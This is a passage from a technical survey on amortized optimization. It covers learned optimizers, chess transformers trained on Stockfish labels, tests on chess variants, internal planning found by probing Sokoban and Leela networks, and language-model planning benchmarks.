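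*A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize* (2024) argues that constraining a learned optimizer to guarantee convergence eventually makes it perform like a hand-designed one. It instead proves a statistical guarantee that the properties needed for convergence carry over from training problems to new ones. But *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) points out that such statistical bounds cover only the distribution that generated the training problems. It trains the optimizer for the worst case over a set of nearby distributions.

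Another approach is to adjust the learned update rule on an adaptation task before using it. *M-L2O* (2023) meta-trains the rule's initial weights so that a gradient step on them produces a good rule, much as MAML learns starting weights for a model. This targets the second-level gap directly, though the adaptation procedure is itself fitted to earlier tasks.

### In-context learning in the same frame

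A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is *in-context learning*. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, describe it and learned optimizers with one formula. Given a task's dataset $D$ and a new input $x$, the prediction is

$$\hat y = f_\gamma\big(x,\; g_\varphi(D)\big),$$

where $g_\varphi$ extracts information from the dataset and $f_\gamma$ uses it to make predictions. They distinguish three kinds of amortization by which of these functions training produces:

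- **Parametric:** $f$ has a fixed form, such as a linear classifier, and a learned $g_\varphi$ supplies its weights. Learned optimizers belong here.
- **Implicit:** $g$ only passes on the examples, and a learned $f_\gamma$ does the rest. In-context learning belongs here.
- **Explicit:** both are learned. $g_\varphi$ compresses the dataset into a short list of numbers, and $f_\gamma$ makes predictions from it.

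One pass can handle only a limited number of examples, so Mittal and colleagues trained transformers to refine an answer over successive small batches, as stochastic gradient descent does. The parametric and explicit systems refine the weights or the short list, while the implicit system refines its prediction for $x$. In their main experiment, they made each task by scrambling the pixels of an image dataset with a random projection and reassigning the labels. The table gives error rates for systems trained on MNIST digit tasks and tested on new digit tasks and on clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST.

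| System and what it receives | Digits, 1 step | Digits, 10 steps | Clothing, 1 step | Clothing, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric, gradients | 76.2% | 39.7% | 66.7% | 43.5% |
| Parametric, examples | 43.9% | 36.6% | 40.5% | 35.3% |
| Parametric, both | 52.3% | 32.0% | 48.2% | 32.0% |
| Explicit, both | 72.5% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 69.5% |
| Implicit, examples | 24.9% | 9.7% | 31.9% | 24.2% |

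More steps usually helped, but the explicit system did worse after ten steps than after one. Mittal and colleagues trained each step only for immediate improvement, which may prepare the system poorly for long runs. The parametric system that received only gradients, an ordinary learned optimizer, did worse than the one that received examples. Mittal and colleagues explain that a gradient discards information about the data, so a rule that uses only gradients cannot reproduce some direct solutions, such as the formula for linear regression. The implicit system had the lowest errors, but it could learn its own form of predictor, while the parametric systems had to use a linear one.

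Training the same systems on clothing tasks gives a rough estimate of the second-level gap. After one step, the implicit system's error on clothing was 31.9% if it had trained on digits and 22.8% if it had trained on clothing. After ten steps, the figures were 24.2% and 17.8%. Refinement thus reduced the extra error from training on the wrong tasks from 9.1 points to 6.4. However, the parametric system that received examples had lower error on digits after training on clothing (29.1%) than after training on digits (36.6%), so training on the most similar tasks is not always best.

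A system with access to a new objective can therefore still fail if it learned how to use objectives on old tasks. Unlike a planner with old values, a learned optimizer always follows gradients of the current loss, so a poorly fitted rule tends to stall or diverge rather than move toward an old task's solution. However, meta-training fixes the outer objective in the rule's weights. Metz and colleagues meta-trained VeLO to minimize the training loss at the end of a run, and it sometimes lets the loss level off or even rise along the way. A user can give VeLO a new loss to minimize, but VeLO has no input for specifying that results should be good halfway through.

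## Chess search distilled into a transformer

A learned optimizer receives gradients of the current loss at every step, whereas a chess network trained on the results of search receives only the board and must rely on what its weights encode about winning. Any resulting drop in performance is fairly easy to study in chess, because strong search programs provide a standard for comparison. Variants of chess also let researchers change the pieces or the goal while keeping most of the rules.

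### Fifteen billion labels from Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search a network can learn. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games between people on the website Lichess. For each legal move in each position, they ran Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, for 50 milliseconds and recorded its estimate of the player's chance of winning. Their dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion of these estimates, called action values. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to compute them.

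Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted a score of $c$ centipawns into a win percentage with a standard formula:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}.$$

An advantage of one pawn is therefore worth about 59%.

The trained models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with up to 270 million parameters. Each model receives a position and a move and predicts the move's win percentage. To play, it evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction, without examining any replies. Because it compares moves only by learned estimates, it is fully amortized in Amos's sense.

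Ruoss and colleagues made one small exception because the network sometimes played indecisively in completely won positions. When the predicted win percentages for its top five moves were all above 99% and Stockfish's evaluations confirmed this, they used Stockfish to choose among the five.

### What the network kept and what it lost

The table gives results from a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players, and from 10,000 chess puzzles. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero are programs that learned by playing against themselves and normally use Monte Carlo tree search.

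| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | None | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | None | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
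| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, source of the labels | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, normal use | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

Elo ratings predict results from rating differences. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

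points per game, counting a draw as half a point. The largest transformer is 412 points below the Stockfish that labeled its data, so Stockfish should take about 91% of the points.

Memorization can't explain the network's strength, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. But the remaining gap is large, and making the network bigger closed it only slowly. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and going to 270 million added only 40 more. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap.

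The choice of label affected performance. In smaller experiments with 9-million-parameter networks, one trained to predict action values solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one trained to predict Stockfish's best move solved 65.7% and was 492 Elo points weaker. Part of this difference came from the amount of data, because each position supplies about 30 action values but only one best move. With equal numbers of labels, the difference was still 252 points. This fits the earlier point about regression onto solutions, since a best-move label doesn't show which other moves are nearly as good and which lose the game.

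A better architecture also helps. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built a transformer whose attention adapts to the geometry of the board and trained it on games from Leela's search. To anchor the rating scale, they fixed Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at 2299. Their 191-million-parameter network reached 2374 when it played its policy's top move, using less than 2% of the older network's computation per move. It reached 2466 when it used its value output to compare the positions one move ahead.

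### The same network with and without search

The effect of search is easier to measure in AlphaZero and Leela, which can play with search turned off, than by comparing a transformer with Stockfish, a very different program. Leela rated 2418 using only its value network and 2858 with 400 simulations per move, a gain of 440 points. AlphaZero rated 1992 using only its value network and 2470 with search, a gain of 478. Measured from the policy networks instead, the gains were 566 points for Leela and 693 for AlphaZero. Neither baseline is quite right, since the full search uses the policy and value networks together.

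These differences also depend on how much search the full program gets. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small network of 6.32 million parameters for two and a half days and tested it with different amounts of search. Its ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits, so they aren't comparable with the ones above.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over previous row |
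|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

This network is rated 798 points below its own 100-search version and 1,593 points below its 100,000-search version, and even that version presumably misses some best moves. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), 100 simulations added only 68 points to a language model trained on board games. The networks and rating pools differ in too many ways to explain the contrast, but search clearly doesn't add a standard amount.

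Part of the shortfall might come from training on the wrong target. Leela's policy network learns to match how often the search visited each move, which isn't the same as learning to win without search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested this by training the Chessformer network further on games it played against itself without search, with winning as the reward. After 2,000 steps, the best of several versions gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points. Longer training might do more, but this attempt recovered very little of what search provides.

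### Why Elo is only a proxy for the gap

In chess, the amortization gap is the value that a network's move gives up compared with the best move in the same position. The gap is defined for a single move, while an Elo difference summarizes the results of whole games against particular opponents, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean a higher Elo rating.

Nobody knows the true value of every chess move. The Stockfish that labeled ChessBench spread its time evenly over all legal moves, including obviously bad ones. When Stockfish could divide roughly the same total time freely among moves, its rating rose from 2711 to 2935. The 412-point difference is therefore between the network and an imperfect teacher.

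The 270-million-parameter transformer's rating also depended on its opponents. On Lichess, it earned 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings are poorly matched, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network had the same weights in both cases, so the 596-point difference is not evidence that its answers to any given position changed.

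A network can fail to win a game without making an error under its training objective. Ruoss and colleagues labeled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning. In one game, their smallest network could have mated in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. Both moves have a gap of zero under these labels. A network that keeps switching between equally scored winning plans may never deliver checkmate, and the resulting draw lowers its rating.

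The network also takes only the current board as input, but whether a move causes a draw by threefold repetition depends on earlier positions. Two identical boards with different histories can therefore have different best moves, much as identical observations in Margossian and Blei's hidden Markov model could have different optimal solutions. A larger network would not fix this. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for moves that would immediately cause a draw by repetition, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid one.

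Puzzle accuracy is not a reliable substitute for Elo or for the gap. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of Chessformer on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80%, the largest improvement in their study, but its rating fell by 258 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Most positions in a game don't contain a winning tactic, and a network trained to find one will presumably play many of them badly.

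Scoring individual moves comes closer to the definition. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark for language models, records how far each move lowers the player's win percentage. The choice of unit still matters. By the formula above, losing a pawn (100 centipawns) lowers the win percentage by about 9 points in an equal position but by about 4 when the player is six pawns ahead.

Move-by-move scores can reveal an instance shift that a rating would hide. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), language models lost 7.79 times more centipawns per move, and made far more illegal moves, in positions unlike their training data than in familiar ones, with the goal unchanged. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found individual puzzles that Leela's policy network gets wrong even though its search-based training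 target would put almost all its weight on the solution.

### Changing the game without retraining

All these comparisons use ordinary chess. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on ChessBench's best moves and tested it on other games without retraining. Before training, they removed the 0.43% of positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as boards with three white queens, to use as unfamiliar tests. The network outputs a move directly, and nothing forces the move to be legal.

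Their network is much weaker than Ruoss and colleagues' network of the same size. It was trained to copy best moves, the target that performed worst in Ruoss and colleagues' comparison, and it was trained on about one-sixteenth as many examples. Its results may not carry over to a stronger network trained on action values.

The first variant, Chess960, shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game. The goal is still checkmate, so this is an instance shift. In tournament play, the network made legal moves 99.36% of the time in Chess960, compared with 99.92% in standard chess. Its opponents were Stockfish at skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20, which weaken the engine by adding noise to its search. The network finished third of six players in standard chess, with 61% of the points, and fifth in Chess960, with 36%.

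The network's opening moves suggest that it carried over habits from standard chess. From the 959 shuffled starting positions, it moved a pawn to d4 or c4 about 72% of the time, while full-strength Stockfish did so 28% of the time. These habits can't explain the tournament result, though, because Mészáros and colleagues had Stockfish play the first ten moves for both sides. The network was also worse in the middlegames that followed.

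Small differences in the rate of illegal moves add up over a game. If errors were independent, the network would play 40 legal moves in a row 97% of the time in standard chess but only 77% of the time in Chess960. If an illegal move counted as a loss, this alone could explain much of the drop in its score.

On Lichess, however, the network seemed to lose almost no strength. Its rating was 1571 in Chess960, against 1550 in standard chess with very short time limits. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also depend on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts them too, whereas Stockfish searches equally well from any starting position. If so, the network's gap could have grown while its rating stayed about the same, because its opponents' gaps also grew.

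The two Lichess ratings are also hard to compare. Each variant has its own rating pool, and the network's 1550 in standard chess put it above 48.5% of players, while its 1571 in Chess960 put it above 42.9%. Its opponents averaged 1572 in standard chess, where 14% of its games were against people, and 2041 in Chess960, where 57% were. The tournament is better evidence about the network because it had the same five engines in both variants.

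### Horde

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, so Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports chess variants.

The network made legal moves 95.96% of the time but finished last of six, with 15% of the points. Its Lichess rating in Horde was 1178, better than only 8.4% of players. Even the weakest level of Fairy-Stockfish, which searches for ways to reach the new goal, won 68 of its 100 games against the network.

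Horde positions are unlike anything in training, and Black has a different objective. The network's input describes the board, the side to move and a few details such as castling rights, but it has no field for the rules of the game, so the network gets no explicit signal of either change.

Only Black has a new goal, while White has 36 pawns and the usual one. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network plays better with the new goal, because they count 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black. By their own table of results, however, the network won only 45 games as Black. The engines playing White won 48, 48, 39, 41 and 29 games against it, or 205 of the 250, and there were no draws. The 76 is the network's total for both colors (31 + 45), which matches its overall score of 15%.

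The network still won more often as Black, but so did every engine:

| Player | Wins as White (of 250) | Wins as Black (of 250) | Odds as Black ÷ odds as White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy-Stockfish 4 | 208 | 231 | 2.5 |
| Fairy-Stockfish 3 | 167 | 211 | 2.7 |
| Fairy-Stockfish 2 | 100 | 156 | 2.5 |
| Fairy-Stockfish 1 | 77 | 141 | 2.9 |
| Fairy-Stockfish 0 | 40 | 93 | 3.1 |
| Transformer | 31 | 45 | 1.6 |

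The odds are wins divided by losses. Black is the better side in this tournament, and the network benefited less from playing Black than the engines did. This could be because the unfamiliar goal hurt its play as Black, but 76 wins are too few to be confident. A rough 95% interval for the network's ratio is 0.9 to 2.5.

White and Black also differ in their pieces, not just their goals. As White, the network has to play with a large number of pawns, and only 94.74% of its moves were legal, compared with 97.18% as Black. It also did poorly on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, where White still had to give checkmate. Its move matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. Many moves may win on such boards, so this figure exaggerates the loss, but strange positions could still explain a poor result in Horde without the changed objective.

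### General skill or the old goal

Mészáros and colleagues say that, as Black, the network "learns the strategy that capturing pieces is advantageous". It can't have learned this from Horde, because its weights were frozen. It had copied millions of Stockfish's moves in standard chess, where winning material usually helps win the game.

Its 45 wins could therefore be evidence of a general skill that survives a change of goal. But the network may still have been playing for checkmate, and taken pawns because that is normally a step toward it. In either case it would capture pawns, which is how Black wins at Horde, so the two objectives mostly agree on these moves. Also, 30 of the 45 wins came against the two weakest levels of opponent. A useful comparison would be a program that captures whenever it safely can and otherwise moves at random. If that program won as often, the network's wins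 would be poor evidence of anything more sophisticated.

A cleaner shift in objective would keep the board the same. Suppose two players used the standard pieces but agreed that whoever gets checkmated wins. The network's input would not include this agreement, so the network would still make its usual moves, which are good for delivering checkmate, even though delivering checkmate now loses the game.

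The version of the study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, makes more cautious claims than the first version. It describes the network's grasp of the rules as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

How well a chess skill generalizes depends on the variant. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan gave simple agents different combinations of 11 strategic features and ran tournaments in seven chess variants. Six features helped in some games and hurt in others, and the most important feature differed in five of the seven variants. The same learned patterns of play can therefore make a network look adaptable in one variant and inflexible in another.

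In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti avoided the problem of strange positions by using the same positions under the rules of both standard chess and atomic chess, in which a capture also destroys the pieces around it. They chose 200 positions where the best standard move is a severe blunder under atomic rules, and gave them to two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded. Unlike the chess transformer, these models could read a statement of the new rule.

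The models lost 2.1 to 4.6 times more win percentage per move under atomic rules than under standard ones. More reasoning narrowed the difference but didn't remove it, and performance collapsed without the rule statement. Sometimes a model correctly worked out why a move failed under atomic rules and then played it anyway. These figures are close to a worst case because of how the positions were selected, and the effect was hidden in an unfiltered sample. Atomic rules also change what each move does to the board, so a model could fail by mispredicting the explosion as well as by still trying to win the standard way.

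## Networks that form plans in their own computation

A chess network that plays without external search may still look ahead. It has many layers, and some other networks apply the same layers repeatedly. Training could lead either kind of network to use these steps to build possible plans and compare them. Such a network would still be fully amortized in Amos's sense, because it never receives a score for any candidate at run time. But its answers would come from something like a solver, so its amortization gap might behave like a solver's.

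### Extra computation as a test

A solver improves its answer as it runs, so a network that contains a solver should have a smaller amortization gap when it runs for more steps. The improvement should be largest on hard instances, which take the longest to solve, and it should extend to instances unlike those in training. A network that retrieves a stored answer should gain nothing from processing the same input again.

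Extra steps can remove only part of the gap. Suppose the network's computation improves a candidate according to some internal criterion $h$, which may differ from the cost $f$ used to measure the gap. Let $y_K$ be the output after $K$ steps and $y_h^\star$ the best solution under $h$. Then

$$\mathrm{gap}(x) = \underbrace{f(y_K; x) - f(y_h^\star; x)}_{\text{unfinished search}} + \underbrace{f(y_h^\star; x) - \min_y f(y; x)}_{\text{wrong criterion}}.$$

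More steps shrink the first term if they bring the candidate closer to $y_h^\star$, but they don't affect the second. This is the same split as for an objective shift, except that the mismatch is now between the training objective and whatever criterion the network learned from it.

### Sokoban without a planner

Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called DRC on Sokoban by ordinary reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. DRC has three layers whose memory has the same grid layout as the board, and it runs through the layers three times before each move. It solved 99%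 of new levels from the basic set, compared with 96% for a large feedforward network and 84% for an agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model.

To test for internal planning, Guez and colleagues made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This raised DRC's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5% but did not help a simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory. On unfamiliar levels with seven boxes instead of four, DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a version with one layer and one pass per move.

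External search still solved more of the hardest levels than the network did on its own. A tree search guided by the small one-layer version solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a nine-layer version alone solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained DRC and examined where extra time before acting helped. Six idle steps at the start raised the solve rate by 4.7%, although the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels with longer solutions benefited more. The network solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the network pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early, which often made the level unsolvable.

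The trained network also gains time to compute without being forced to wait, by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles start in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the network to idle for six steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each circle with the same number of idle steps, the network followed its original route for at least 30 further steps in at least 60% of levels. The computation during a circle therefore seems to matter more than the walking.

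### Reading and changing the plan

These results are consistent with internal planning, but a network could also use extra time in some other way. Researchers therefore looked for plans in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while running, with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from the activations.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a DRC network to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions form a map of the network's intended routes. The maps became more accurate over 15 extra passes through the layers. They often grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, much like a bidirectional search.

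A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the plan changed the agent's behavior. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. When they tried to redirect the agent's own path, they succeeded in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random patterns of similar size. When they tried to redirect a box, they succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

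Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they edited the activations to send a box in a specific different direction, they succeeded 49.3% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. After they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead, so the edits had changed its current plan but not how it chose among plans.

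### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. The network's memory consists of many grids, called channels. In some of them, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed in a particular direction. The network builds a plan in these channels as follows:

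1. The board image activates squares next to boxes and targets, which starts short path segments.
2. The recurrent weights extend each segment one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favor continuing straight over turning.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Channels for different directions suppress one another, so the strongest path through a square survives.

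Erasing the stored values in all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't mainly due to the number of channels erased. In one level, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Four other networks trained from different random starting points developed the same main components.

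The 2024 study found no sign that the network held several plans at once and chose between them, but reported this with low confidence. The competing paths found in 2025 come closer to a choice between plans, but the network compares how strongly the paths are activated rather than their predicted rewards.

The same analysis explained a failure on larger boards. DRC trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but its recurrent core can process boards of any size once its final layers are replaced. In the 2024 study, a version with probes in place of these layers solved 221 of 486 levels within the original size and 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It solved simple zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on all larger ones, however many idle steps it received.

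The network's procedure for finding paths works on larger boards, although the extra-computation test alone would suggest that it has no general procedure. Its strength was tuned to short distances. In the 2025 study, path activations faded as the paths grew longer, because training had never required very long ones. When the researchers multiplied certain recurrent weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25, though larger multipliers sometimes made its plans unstable. This resembles the second-level gap of a learned optimizer, where running a poorly fitted rule for longer doesn't help. So a lack of improvement with extra steps doesn't rule out an internal solver, although improvement is evidence of one.

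### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Leela's policy network is harder to test with extra computation, because it processes each position once through 15 different layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, instead looked for future moves in the network's activations. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In each, they focused on the third move, which the player makes after the opponent's reply.

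Their main method was *activation patching*. They changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed board, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. If this lowered the probability of the correct move, the network was using information stored at that square. They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct move.

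In one middle layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest reduction from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Removing this single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

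These experiments show look-ahead along one line of play in puzzles selected to require it, but they do not test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used 609 puzzles with two promising lines and found that disrupting the squares in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, although the probe's accuracy there was low. How far ahead the network looked and which attention heads it used depended on the type of position.

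More layers generally produce better moves. Sandmann and colleagues read out a preferred move after each layer and had the resulting players compete. Playing strength rose from 351 Elo at the input to 993 after six layers, 1670 after fourteen and 2268 at the final output. These layers have different weights, so running more of them differs from giving a recurrent network more steps.

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but later layers replaced it with a worse one. The network still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. In 68% of these puzzles, the replacement was a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. Yet the value output, which shares its layers with the policy output, rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases.

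Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favored safe play, which is usually sensible but sometimes rules out a winning sacrifice. They added a pattern to the activations that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

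### Redirected plans and replaced criteria

An internal planner can change its plan because its target has moved or because the standard for judging plans has changed. In Sokoban, the target positions are part of the board, and so of the problem instance. They differ from level to level, and the network builds its plan backward from them. Moving a target, either on the board or in the network's channels that represent targets, should therefore redirect the plan.

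The requirement that boxes end up on targets is part of the objective. The network doesn't receive it as an input, and no one has found a single place where it is stored. The researchers found its effects in the weights that start, extend and erase paths. Making the network keep boxes *off* the targets would mean replacing this requirement. Moving the represented targets would not do this.

The following table separates what each intervention changed from what it left alone.

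| Intervention | Changed | Left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues: favoring a longer route | The route | Getting boxes onto targets |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024): editing a box's direction | The current plan | The way the network forms later plans |
| Jenner and colleagues: patching a future move's square | Information about that move | The way the network judges moves |
| Cruz: disrupting one line of play | Which line the network follows | The preference for winning lines |
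| Sandmann and colleagues: reducing the weight on threats | The balance between safety and attack | The general preference for strong moves |

The interventions in Sokoban redirected plans, while those in chess mostly removed information the network was using. Only Sandmann and colleagues changed how the network evaluated its options, and they adjusted only one consideration. As far as these tests can show, the steered network still played to win by the usual rules.

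Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to identifying the criterion by which the Sokoban network selects a path. They gave it two partly completed paths from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network selected the longer path when both were two squares short of completion, but the shorter path when the longer one was three squares short and the shorter one was two. It appears to select whichever path connects first and most strongly, regardless of length.

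The training reward, by contrast, subtracts 0.1 per step. If we count only the pushes, the longer path earns 0.6 less reward, and this loss belongs to the "wrong criterion" term in the equation above. In normal play the two criteria usually agree, because paths grow at a steady rate and shorter ones connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself optimizes for some objective, though whether that label fits depends on how much a learned criterion like this should count as an objective.

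This distinction leads to different predictions for extra computation. On a new board with targets in new places, more steps should help, up to the limits of the network's learned procedure. If the reward instead gave the agent 1 for each box off target at the end, a solved four-box level would score 0 and an untouched one 4. Extra idle steps at the start would then tend to lower the score, because they help the network put more boxes on targets.

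### Language models with goals in the prompt

Some language models also have internal procedures that resemble search. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) studied a model that computes which points in a network of links can be reached from which others, using its hidden activations and without writing anything. After pruning, eight components did the repeated part of the computation. The model's internal state kept track of the points reached so far, and an attention head helped trace the next ones. On problems 7 to 12 links long, this procedure was faster than following one link at a time.

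Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model usually receives its goal as part of its input. It can also write out intermediate reasoning, which gives it more computation and lets it check a candidate plan against the stated goal. When it does this, it is semi-amortized, although its training determines how well it applies the goal.

Planning benchmarks test how well models handle new goals. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks in eight areas, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and Sokoban. The prompt gives the available actions, the starting state and the goal in a formal language, and the model must write a complete plan without using tools. A separate program checks whether the plan works.

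They then replaced the names of all actions, objects and relationships with random strings. This does not change the structure of any task or its correct plans, so it does not affect conventional planners. The renaming is an instance shift that changes how the task is described but not its goal.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
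| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The table shows a clear trend, although newer models have since replaced all the language models in it. GPT-4.1 depended entirely on familiar names, while Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched a leading conventional planner without them. Each task has its own starting state and goal, so the scores also show that the models can plan for many goals they have not seen before.

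Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recognized some of the disguised tasks. In its written reasoning, it regularly identified four of the eight areas, such as Sokoban, from their structure. But its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in those four areas and from 141 to 134 in the other four, so recognition can't account for most of its success with random names.

Other tests use ordinary words with misleading meanings. One version listed in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) renames the actions for moving blocks "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed increasing shares of the terms in small block-stacking problems. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The model attempted every problem, but more of its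 plans contained actions that were malformed or impossible at that point.

These tests change the wording or the target state, but any valid plan always counts as a success, which can hide a large amortization gap under a stricter objective. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved block-stacking tasks by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from scratch. Suppose a tower of ten blocks is already correct except that the top block should be on the table. The shortest plan takes two actions, lifting the top block and putting it down. Taking the whole tower apart takes 18 actions and rebuilding the lower nine blocks takes 16, for a total of 34. Both plans have a gap of zero if only validity matters, but the longer one has a gap of 32 if the objective is to minimize the number of actions.

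Co and Konuganti's atomic chess experiment is closer to a test of changed evaluation. In that experiment, more reasoning reduced the extra losses but didn't eliminate them. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for tasks with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (pieces of text), but still solved fewer of them. These tests didn't vary the amount of reasoning on a given task, so they don't show how much the extra reasoning helped.

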